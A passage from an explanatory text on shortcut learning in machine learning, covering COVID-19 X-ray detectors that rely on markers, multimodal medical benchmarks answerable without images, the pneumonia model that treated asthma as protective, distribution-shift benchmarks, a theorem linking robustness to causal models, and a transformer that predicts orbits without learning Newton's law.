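DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt detectors of this kind using two datasets. The first combined 408 positive images, which other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The second, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts, came from the Valencia region of Spain. Its 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals, and its 96,270 negative images came from a single hospital in a different period.

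The networks had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on held-out images from their own datasets, but only 0.76 and 0.70 when DeGrave and colleagues tested each on the other dataset. Since guessing gives 0.5, one network lost about half of its advantage over chance and the other lost about 60%. Choosing more similar sources had not prevented the drop.

To find the cause, the researchers used attribution maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but also the left-right markers, arrows, image edges and the position of the shoulders. Such maps can mislead, so the researchers also trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The generator changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but it often changed the markers and borders too.

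Finally, they edited the images. In one test, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The detector's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the uninfected patient, but fell only from above 99.99% to about 99% for the infected patient, so the detector did not rely on the marker alone. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image, and hardly any had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image also raised the estimated probability, although it remained low.

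Accuracy can drop at a new hospital for reasons other than a shortcut. The positive images from publications might have shown more obvious disease than those from Valencia, where a laboratory test determined the label. DeGrave and colleagues repeated the comparison, counting Valencia images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap in accuracy remained. Using simpler models did not close it either.

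### When an external test reveals a shortcut

Testing on held-out images from the same dataset could not have revealed the problem, because those images contained the same shortcut. Comparing results within each hospital exposed the shortcut in the pneumonia data, but this comparison is impossible when each source contains only one label.

An external test reveals a shortcut if the new data break its link with the diagnosis. The tokens used at the NIH and Mount Sinai, for example, cannot help a detector rank patients within Indiana. But other shortcuts may also work at the new hospital. Hospitals often use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department. Suppose that, at two hospitals, 80% of pneumonia patients and 20% of other patients have portable X-rays. A model that predicts pneumonia whenever the X-ray is portable is right 80% of the time at both, so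 an external test shows no drop in accuracy. At a clinic without portable scanners, it would miss every case of pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues give a real example of the same risk. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled as collapsed lung also show a tube. A model that detects tubes might do well at many hospitals but miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need a diagnosis. Treatment can also mislead models that don't use images, as it did when a pneumonia risk model counted asthma as protective.

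DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body in both of their datasets. A COVID-19 detector could exploit either feature if it was related to the diagnosis in the same way in both datasets. They conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from signs of disease. This is plausible, but their experiments do not measure how much of the remaining AUC came from shortcuts that worked in both datasets.

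External validation is therefore more useful when the new hospitals differ from the old ones in their machines, patients and routines. Better data collection can also remove some shortcuts before training. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution supply both positive and negative cases and that clinicians help identify possible confounders.

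Developers can also check a dataset before they train a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of difference, such as image sharpness or contrast. If one network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open dataset that computer scientists compiled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. This check can only rule out the shortcuts that the networks are designed to detect.

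### Frontier models without the images

Multimodal models, which accept both text and images, can use another kind of shortcut by answering a question about an X-ray from the question's wording or the list of possible answers. Testers can check for this by removing the image.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks named after medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each question included a short case description and at least one image. Clinicians helped select 175 NEJM questions that required the image, whose text might ask only "What is the diagnosis?". Guessing would give 20% accuracy on these. The table shows five models' accuracy with and without the image. The sixth, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly on both benchmarks.

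| Model | NEJM | JAMA | 175 questions that require the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% / 67.6% | 86.6% / 82.9% | 66.3% / 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 65.0% | 84.8% / 74.9% | 67.4% / 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% / 67.0% | 84.8% / 82.7% | 61.7% / 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% / 66.5% | 80.5% / 78.4% | 58.9% / 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% / 37.3% | 69.9% / 68.9% | 46.3% / 3.4% |

GPT-4o scored far below chance on the last set because it often refused to answer without an image. Gu and colleagues suggest that refusing was the more appropriate behaviour, although it lowers the benchmark score. They attribute the other models' scores to shortcuts such as relying on common diagnoses, familiar combinations of words and questions memorised during training.

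They then replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, and GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 20%. A model that had memorised the right answer should still have picked it out, so GPT-5 had probably been using clues in how the original options related to one another. With the image, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, since a model that can interpret the image can easily rule out irrelevant options. Reordering the options had a smaller effect. GPT-5 got ten fewer of the 175 questions right without the image, while o4-mini's score did not change.

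For 40 other questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They interpret this as brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. The result also shows that GPT-5 used the images. If it had ignored them, it would still have given the old answer 83.3% of the time and could have given the new one at most 16.7% of the time.

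### Answers based on images that do not exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 questions, in medicine and other fields, that mentioned an image but did not supply one. On average, the models described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time, without expressing any doubt. If a patient's scan failed to upload, such a model could return a diagnosis instead of asking for the scan.

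Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, four leading models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. This measure overstates how much the text reveals, because it includes what a model would get by guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them keeps 71% of its accuracy.

Asadi and colleagues also write that, on each benchmark, every model gained less from the images than it scored without them, but their own counts show an exception. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 758 of the 2,000 expert-level medical questions in MedXpertQA-MM without images, or 37.9%. With images it scored 77.8%, a gain of 39.9 percentage points.

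Their strongest example is a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards. They trained it on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On the benchmark's private test set, it outscored every frontier multimodal model they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It had the highest in-distribution accuracy, but it cannot be a sound X-ray reader because it never receives an X-ray. As with the COVID-19 detectors, the training and test data contained the same accidental clues. This result does not show that the multimodal models used those clues, because they were not trained in the same way.

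The wording of the instructions also affects scores. Without the images, GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the questions as usual. A tester who tells the model that the image is missing may therefore overlook some questions that it can answer without the image.

Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly without its image. This filter left 240 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. But the filter also removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of questions. On the remaining questions, the text led every model to a wrong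 answer, which may explain why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures.

### Can a model answer without the image and still use it?

A model can answer correctly without the image by using legitimate clinical clues in the text. Doctors can often make a diagnosis from a patient's age, symptoms and test results before looking at a scan. Clinicians working with Gu and colleagues judged the JAMA questions to be mostly answerable from the text, which would explain why removing the images made so little difference. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) separates the use of such clues from the use of patterns in how the wrong options are written, which is not appropriate for diagnosis, by also testing models with the answer options alone.

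Guessing from base rates is also reasonable when a model has no better information, and the same model may use an image properly when given one. To find out whether it does, testers have to change the image rather than remove it.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, did this with yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They kept the question but swapped in another patient's X-ray, for which the correct answer was sometimes the same and sometimes the opposite. The table covers questions the model answered correctly with the original X-ray. A perfect reader would score 100% in both columns.

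| Model | Kept its answer when the correct answer stayed the same | Changed its answer when the correct answer was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 77.7% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 76.1% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 74.3% | 48.4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 86.4% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 100% | 0% |

Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen used the X-ray, but unreliably. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the correct answer stayed the same (13.6%) as when it was reversed, so its changes did not track the diagnosis. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question.

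Swapping the X-rays changed many of Qwen's answers, even though it kept 64.3% of its correct answers with no image at all. The no-image result alone could suggest that Qwen hardly needed the X-rays. Gemma declined to answer any question about a finding when it had no image, but it still kept nearly half of its correct answers when an X-ray with the opposite finding should have changed them.

The mix of questions can hide these differences. In one part of the test, every finding asked about was present, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. A text-only model scored 91.8% there, 4.5 percentage points more than Gemma. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also used balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on cases with the finding and its accuracy on cases without it. Giving the same answer every time scores 50% on this measure, and the text-only model scored 49.4% on the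 questions about findings. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

Average accuracy can also hide the effect of images because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. In *JMed48k* (2026), which uses questions from Japanese medical licensing exams, removing the images changed whether the answer was right on 16.3% of questions but barely changed the overall score.

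Images matter more in some tasks than these exams suggest. On *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark based on real online consultations in China, frontier models scored between 23.2 and 35.1 without patients' images and 14 to 20 points higher with them. *IMCBench* (2026) found a smaller effect on the safety of models' advice in medical conversations. Removing the image lowered the average score by 0.18 on a five-point scale, while removing the patient's history lowered it by 0.23. A benchmark score alone does not show how much images matter for a particular model and task.

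### How removing evidence differs from the other tests

If a model still answers correctly after a tester removes the relevant evidence, the rest of the input was enough for that answer. Its accuracy on such questions therefore doesn't show that it uses the image appropriately. To show that the model is unsound, the tester must also show that, when the relevant evidence is present, the model fails to respond to it or relies on inappropriate clues. Swapping the evidence instead of removing it tests this more directly.

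A sound model should keep its answer in a robustness test and change it when the tester swaps in an X-ray with the opposite finding. If the tester removes the X-ray, the model should decline to answer or answer only as far as the text legitimately supports. A shift test leaves the evidence intact but uses cases from a new source.

LLaVA-Med's constant "yes" makes no use of the X-ray, yet it is robust at any radius, like a classifier that labels every input "dog". It would also count as generalising to any new hospital where the findings in question were equally common, because its accuracy there would be the same.

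## The pneumonia risk model that counted asthma as protective

An X-ray detector that recognises the hospital may lose accuracy at a new one, so an external test may expose this. In the mid-1990s, researchers found a pattern in hospital records that such a test could easily have missed. Several of their models had learned to predict a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, and the same would have been true at any hospital that treated asthma patients in the same way.

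### The rule and its cause

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the original study, in which several institutions tested machine learning on healthcare problems. One goal was to predict a pneumonia patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2017) summarises the home treatment as antibiotics and a request to call if the patient didn't feel better.

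Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers nevertheless decided against using the networks on patients, because a less accurate model made of readable rules included a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital treatment, their risk of dying would have been much higher. A hospital that relied on the model's rule that asthma lowers risk would have sent home patients whose low death rate depended on intensive care.

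The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have removed asthma from the data and retrained the networks, but they were more worried about patterns they hadn't discovered. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but its developers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

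### An additive model that people can read and edit

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the original datasets to see whether a more accurate model could be equally easy to read. The dataset contained 46 features, such as age, heart rate and blood test results, for each of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. The researchers trained models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

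They used a generalised additive model (GAM), which has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death. The function g converts this probability into log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of death to the probability of survival. β₀ is a baseline, and each fⱼ is a curve that gives how much one feature adds to or subtracts from the log odds. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

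A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to log odds of about −2.2. In the pneumonia model, being 86 adds 0.35, which raises the risk to 13.6% if nothing else changes. Being under 50 subtracts 0.27, which lowers it to 7.8%. A doctor can check each feature's curve separately because its contribution doesn't depend on the patient's other features.

Some features matter in combination, so the researchers also trained a version called GA²M, which adds terms for pairs of features. It used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, and each pair's term can be shown as a heat map. The table compares these models with logistic regression and with two methods that are hard to interpret because they combine many small models.

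| Model | AUC on the pneumonia test set |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 |
| GAM | 0.8542 |
| GA²M | 0.8576 |

The differences are small, but they show that a readable model need not be less accurate on this kind of data. The neural networks in the original study beat logistic regression on this dataset by about 0.02, only slightly more than GA²M did.

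GA²M also learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Its asthma graph showed this effect, and a developer could set the graph to zero or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. The model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which the researchers in the original study had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, and they recommend investigating before changing the graphs.

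The readable model was still unsound because it contained the same rule as before. The data also do not show how to correct it. Setting the asthma term to zero treats asthma as irrelevant to risk, which still understates the danger of sending these patients home. Redrawing the graph requires an estimate of how many would die without intensive care, which has to come from medical knowledge.

Deleting the asthma feature and retraining the model might not remove the pattern either. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature can change the graphs of correlated features. Wheezing was another of the 46 features, so a retrained model might treat it as protective instead.

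### How an accurate rule can cause deaths

Testing at other hospitals might not reveal the problem. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients with pneumonia die if they receive intensive care and 20% die if they don't, while 10% of other pneumonia patients die under their usual treatment. If every hospital in the region sends asthma patients to intensive care, a model trained on their records will predict a risk of 5% for asthma patients and 10% for the others.

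These predictions are right at every hospital in the region. They remain right at a hospital where 30% of pneumonia patients have asthma instead of 10%, because the death rate within each group is the same. The worst-group accuracy described earlier would not help, because the predictions are right for both groups.

Suppose a hospital with 1,000 asthma patients and 9,000 others uses the model to decide who needs intensive care. The model ranks the asthma patients as the safest, so the hospital stops giving them intensive care, and their deaths rise from 50 to 200.

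The model would even score better than a safer one in tests before use. On the hospital's existing records, ranking asthma patients as the safest gives an AUC of 0.526, while ranking them as the most at risk would give 0.474, which is worse than guessing.

Bank supervisors require a comparison of predictions with later outcomes as well as a review of conceptual soundness. Here, that comparison would reveal the error only after the additional deaths. It could also make a safe model look wrong. If a model predicted that 20% of asthma patients would die, and the hospital responded with intensive care that cut the death rate to 5%, the prediction would look four times too high.

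To decide who needs intensive care, the hospital must compare each patient's risk with and without it. For asthma patients, the records contain only the risk with intensive care, because all of them received it. Randomly withholding it from some patients would provide the risk without it, but Caruana and colleagues note that such experiments are usually unethical.

Adversarial attacks would not reveal the problem either. Asthma is a yes-or-no entry, and in a purely additive model, small changes to a patient's heart rate or blood test results do not affect the asthma term.

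### Accuracy on the line

Researchers have built benchmarks that use external test sets to compare how well models generalise. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most leading benchmarks cannot show whether a model relies on spurious features.

Two earlier findings had suggested that spurious features were less of a problem than people feared. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared training methods on seven datasets and found that ordinary training, done carefully, worked as well as methods designed for new environments. Other researchers found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually had higher accuracy on out-of-distribution data too. This pattern is called "accuracy on the line" because a plot of one accuracy against the other, with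 a point for each model, shows the points close to a rising line.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, give a formal definition, which they take from a 2021 paper by Miller and colleagues. Let A(f) be the accuracy of model f in distribution and B(f) its accuracy on the new data. The models lie on a line if, for some slope a and small tolerance t,

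|Φ⁻¹(A(f)) − a · Φ⁻¹(B(f))| ≤ t for every model f.

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a gain of one percentage point is harder to achieve. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. If a is 2 and t is 0, a model with an in-distribution accuracy of 84.1% scores 69.1% on the new data, and one with 97.7% scores 84.1%.

If models gained in-distribution accuracy by using shortcuts that failed elsewhere, more accurate models should do worse on new data. Many researchers therefore took accuracy on the line as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. But Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. A benchmark that still shows accuracy on the line doesn't meet them, so good results there can't rule out shortcuts.

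*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states one such condition, that the new data must either reverse the spurious correlation or weaken it enough. An invented example shows why a small change is insufficient. Suppose a core feature gives the right answer 80% of the time everywhere, while a marker gives it 95% of the time in the training data and 85% of the time in the new data. A model that uses the marker is then more accurate on both sets than a model that uses the core feature, so the benchmark rewards the shortcut. The core-feature model does better on the new data only if the marker is right less than 80% of the time there.

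ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, meets this condition in only one of its three parts. The correlation between colour and label is positive in the first two parts and reversed in the third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that standard methods were highly accurate on the first two parts and failed on the third. Tests on only the first two parts would have missed this failure.

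Testing the model on more hospitals will not expose the asthma rule if they all send asthma patients to intensive care. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, which are events, such as a pandemic, that change the usual correlations without an experiment. If a surge of patients filled a hospital's intensive care beds, the hospital's records might show what happened to asthma patients who received ordinary care. But a surge would also change other things, such as how ill patients were when they arrived, so a tester could not attribute every wrong prediction to the asthma rule.

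### When the average hides a failure

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney and colleagues (2022) report cases in which more accurate models do worse on new data. They found this pattern in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used to detect cancer at different hospitals, and in four of the five other datasets they examined. They say a large earlier study never observed it.

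Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues show that models with higher accuracy in distribution can tend to do better on a new dataset overall but worse on a large subset of it. They trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth. The correlation between accuracy in distribution and accuracy on the whole fifth collection was 0.86. The researchers then searched for a large set of images with as low a correlation as possible, and found 55,000 images, 77% of the collection, for which it was −0.60.

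Both correlations can be true if the gains on the remaining images are large. Suppose one model is 5 percentage points less accurate than another on 77% of the images but 40 points more accurate on the other 23%. Its overall accuracy is then about 5 points higher.

The researchers used some of the models to search for images that gave a negative correlation, then checked the result on other models. The check matters because a search designed to find a negative correlation could easily succeed on the models it used. Randomly chosen images gave a strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often misclassified gave a weak positive one, so difficult or mislabelled images alone do not explain the result. The size of the sets with a negative correlation varied between benchmarks. In PACS, which tests whether models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons can recognise sketches,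 the largest set with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

The method finds images on which better models tend to fail, but it doesn't identify the feature responsible. In the X-ray experiment, models that were more accurate overall did worse on patients with disorders of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central part of the chest. Clinicians can look for a shortcut in these groups. However, a negative correlation between overall accuracy and accuracy on a group need not come from a shortcut. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to produce a negative correlation.

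### When generalisation requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under certain assumptions, a system that does well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model.

A causal model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, plus the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. It can predict the result of an intervention, such as the death rate if a hospital stopped giving anyone intensive care. A table of correlations generally can't, because the correlations may depend on the hospital's current practice.

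In the theorem, an agent is any system that receives information, makes a decision and gets a score. A classifier is an agent whose decision is the label it predicts. An agent's regret is how far its expected score falls below the best expected score it could have achieved. The shifts are interventions that change one or more variables by a fixed rule, such as setting a variable to a constant or adding 2 to it. A shift can also be a mixture of interventions, each occurring with a given probability.

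The main assumptions are as follows:

1. The agent's decision does not affect its score by changing the environment. Predicting the weather satisfies this assumption, but choosing a patient's treatment does not.
2. The best decision depends on the environment, so at least some shifts change it.
3. The agent has low regret under every mixture of these interventions on any variable in the environment, including variables that it cannot observe.

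The agent is also told which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so the result also applies to agents that do well without being told. The theorem assumes that the variables include all common causes, and it excludes rare, finely balanced environments in which a variable can change without affecting any decision.

The proof works by varying the mixture of interventions until the agent changes its decision. In a simplified, made-up example, the agent must guess whether Y is 0 or 1, and scores 1 point if right. A hidden variable X affects Y. When someone sets X to 1, Y is 1 with probability 0.8. A tester wants to infer this probability from the agent's guesses.

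The tester tells the agent that X will be set to 1 with probability q, and that otherwise Y will be set directly to 0. The probability that Y is 1 is then 0.8q. An agent with no regret guesses 0 when 0.8q is below 0.5 and 1 when it is above 0.5, so it changes its guess at q = 0.625. From this, the tester can calculate the unknown probability that Y is 1 when X is set to 1, which is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

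The tester can repeat this with X set to 0. If the probability of Y changes, X affects Y. Richens and Everitt prove that the answers to similar questions are enough to recover all the causes of the agent's score and the probabilities that connect them. The agent could answer these questions only if it already had this information in some form.

If the agent has a little regret, the tester's answer is approximate. With a regret of at most 0.02 in the example, the agent might change its guess at any q from 0.6125 to 0.6375, so the tester's estimate would be between 0.784 and 0.816. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, though the recovered model may be missing weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under these shifts.

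Ordinary test sets fall far short of the third assumption. Data from five hospitals provide only five shifts, and the hospitals may all share the same treatment practices. The theorem's shifts include one in which nobody receives intensive care. To predict deaths accurately under that shift, a model in the invented example would need to know that 20% of asthma patients die without intensive care. No training method can extract this number from records in which every asthma patient received intensive care, so a model trained only on those records could not be expected to pass.

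The first assumption also rules out using the model to decide who receives care, because that decision affects whether the patient survives. Richens and Everitt expect they could extend the theorem to such decisions. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a paper that appears from its title to contain this extension, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

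The theorem limits what we can conclude from the invented example with the core measurement and the marker, where a rule that used only the marker could generalise because the table covered one shift at a time. Such a rule could not have low regret under every intervention, because some interventions change the marker without changing the label. Generalisation in the theorem's strong sense therefore requires knowledge of causes. But the theorem is about the information that an agent's decisions contain, and it does not show that a network uses this information in a way a person would recognise as appropriate.

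### Appropriate for prediction but not for a decision

Whether training models to ignore spurious correlations would prevent the asthma rule depends on what "spurious" means. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use the word for features that may be correlated with the label only during training. The correlation between asthma and survival would not be spurious in this sense, because it holds wherever hospitals treat asthma patients in the same way.

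In *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 200 papers and analysed 65 in depth. In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious if it is not causal but arises by chance or because a third variable affects both. Bell and Wang found that machine learning researchers usually use one of four other meanings. The table applies all five meanings to the asthma rule in the invented example.

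| Meaning | A model should use only correlations that... | Is the asthma rule spurious? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | are causal | No, if the groups are otherwise alike |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | No for predicting deaths under current care; yes for deciding who needs it |
| Generalisability | hold in new data | No, while hospitals keep treating asthma patients in the same way |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the task | Yes, if the task is deciding whom to admit |
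| Harmfulness | do no harm | Yes, if hospitals act on it |

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it also leads hospitals to provide intensive care, which improves survival. In the invented example the second effect is larger, so having asthma lowers a patient's overall risk of death from 10% to 5%. A developer who allowed only causal features would therefore keep the rule that asthma lowers risk. To decide who needs intensive care, the developer needs a different causal quantity, the effect of asthma on risk when patients don't receive intensive care.

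Bell and Wang also give an example of a useful non-causal correlation. The moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so moonlight could help predict the tide. Someone planning a boat trip could use this prediction, even though installing floodlights would not raise the tide. A correlation can therefore be suitable for prediction without being suitable for choosing an intervention.

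The different meanings can also conflict. A program that screens job applicants might closely imitate an experienced recruiter, including the recruiter's prejudices, which would make it human-like but harmful. A program that detects abusive comments might learn that comments mentioning a minority group are often abusive. This correlation can be accurate and stable, because such groups receive a lot of abuse, but using it would lead the program to flag harmless comments by or about their members.

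Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious usually depends on what developers or users want from a model rather than on a property of the data. The choice of task does depend on what people want, because the data cannot determine it. But once a hospital has decided to use a model to allocate intensive care, it is a matter of fact whether withdrawing that care would raise deaths among asthma patients from 5% to 20%.

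Datta and colleagues' definition of conceptual soundness allows for this because it refers to a model's intended task. The same model may be sound for estimating how many pneumonia patients will die next winter under current practice and unsound for deciding whom to treat. A reviewer who sees only the model and its test results cannot tell which task it is for. Even a model used only for forecasting can end up affecting treatment. If hospital managers see that few asthma patients are expected to die and reduce the number of intensive care beds, the forecast will no longer be accurate.

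## A transformer that predicts planetary orbits without Newton's law

Doctors could reject the asthma rule because they knew how hospitals treat asthma patients, but nobody could write down the complete correct rule for predicting deaths from pneumonia. Simulated planets follow a rule we know completely, Newton's law of gravitation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict orbits and then tested whether it could apply that law.

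### Predicting new orbits

The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 109 million adjustable numbers. It learned to predict the next position in a list, much as a language model learns to predict the next word in a text. It trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's. For each system, the data listed the x and y coordinates of every body at intervals of either a week or six months. The coordinates ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the average distance between Earth and the Sun). The researchers divided this range into 7,000 bins, and the network chose a bin as a language model chooses a word.

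On solar systems outside the training set, the network's R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. Because planets move slowly, guessing that a planet stays where it is gives a harder baseline to beat. The squared error of that guess was about 6,000 times the network's for one step ahead and about 1,000 times for 100 steps ahead.

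The test systems were new, but they came from the same distribution as the training systems, so these figures measure in-distribution accuracy. Our solar system, which the researchers used in a later test, also lies within the training distribution by design. The figures don't show how accurately the network would predict other kinds of orbit, such as that of a planet with a heavy neighbour.

### Predicting forces

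Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. The force on the planet points towards the star.

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict this force by continuing its training on a small new dataset. They first used the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system and supplied the correct force at 1% of the points. They scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removed the effect of the masses. The network only had to learn that the force points towards the Sun and weakens with the square of the distance, but its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

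They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in a larger set of 10,000 solar systems. The training data included 9,000 of these systems and two labelled points from each of the other 1,000. Masses don't change within a system, so someone who knew the law could calculate every other force in it from one labelled point. To see what rule the network's predictions followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. They ran it on five random samples of the predictions, each of which they call a galaxy.

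| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted forces |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of the formulas contains both masses and the distance. The formulas for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 leave out distance, and their values always lie between 0.54 and 1. Under Newton's law, the force on a planet 42 AU from its star is about 1/20,000 of the force at 0.3 AU, and the training orbits covered that range of sizes. As a control, the researchers ran the same search on the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The search found Newton's law in all five samples, so it can find the law when the predictions follow it.

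Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. They may be reading too much into the formulas. One fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If its errors follow no simple pattern, a search for short formulas could return a different poor fit for each sample. The results show that the predictions do not obey Newton's law, but they are weaker evidence that the network follows five other laws.

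In the original data, a planet's own mass barely affected its path around a much heavier star, so the network could learn almost nothing about planets' masses from their orbits. The researchers therefore trained another network on 10 million systems of two bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. Symbolic regression on its force predictions gave F ∝ m₁/e^r, which is also wrong.

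General language models are trained on text that covers Newton's law, so Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the task on three reasoning models from 2025. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of those positions. They told the models that the planet orbited the sun, but not that the numbers to predict were forces. According to the July 2025 version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the formulas that fitted the predictions did not depend on distance: F ∝ m₁ for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude Sonnet 4.

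The models missed a relationship that can be worked out from the example prompt. At the position (−26.06, −7.01), the squared distance from the sun is about 728.3 and the given force is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing their product, 0.0212, by the squared distance at the last position in the list, 656.5, gives the force there, about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. But the force changes by only about 11% within this system and differs more than tenfold between systems, so a formula containing only a mass could fit much of the data. With five systems, the formulas are weak evidence of how these models handle gravity in general.

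### The inductive-bias probe

Force is only one of the quantities that Newton's theory covers. Vafa and colleagues also wanted a more general test of whether a network uses a theory when it learns something new. Many rules fit any small dataset, and a learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to pick some of them over others. A physicist given a few measurements of a planet would consider rules that depend on its position, velocity and mass, and a network that had learned the same theory should do the same.

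The test needs a theory's state, the list of quantities that determine what happens next. For one planet and one star, the state consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity, six numbers in all. The test then works as follows:

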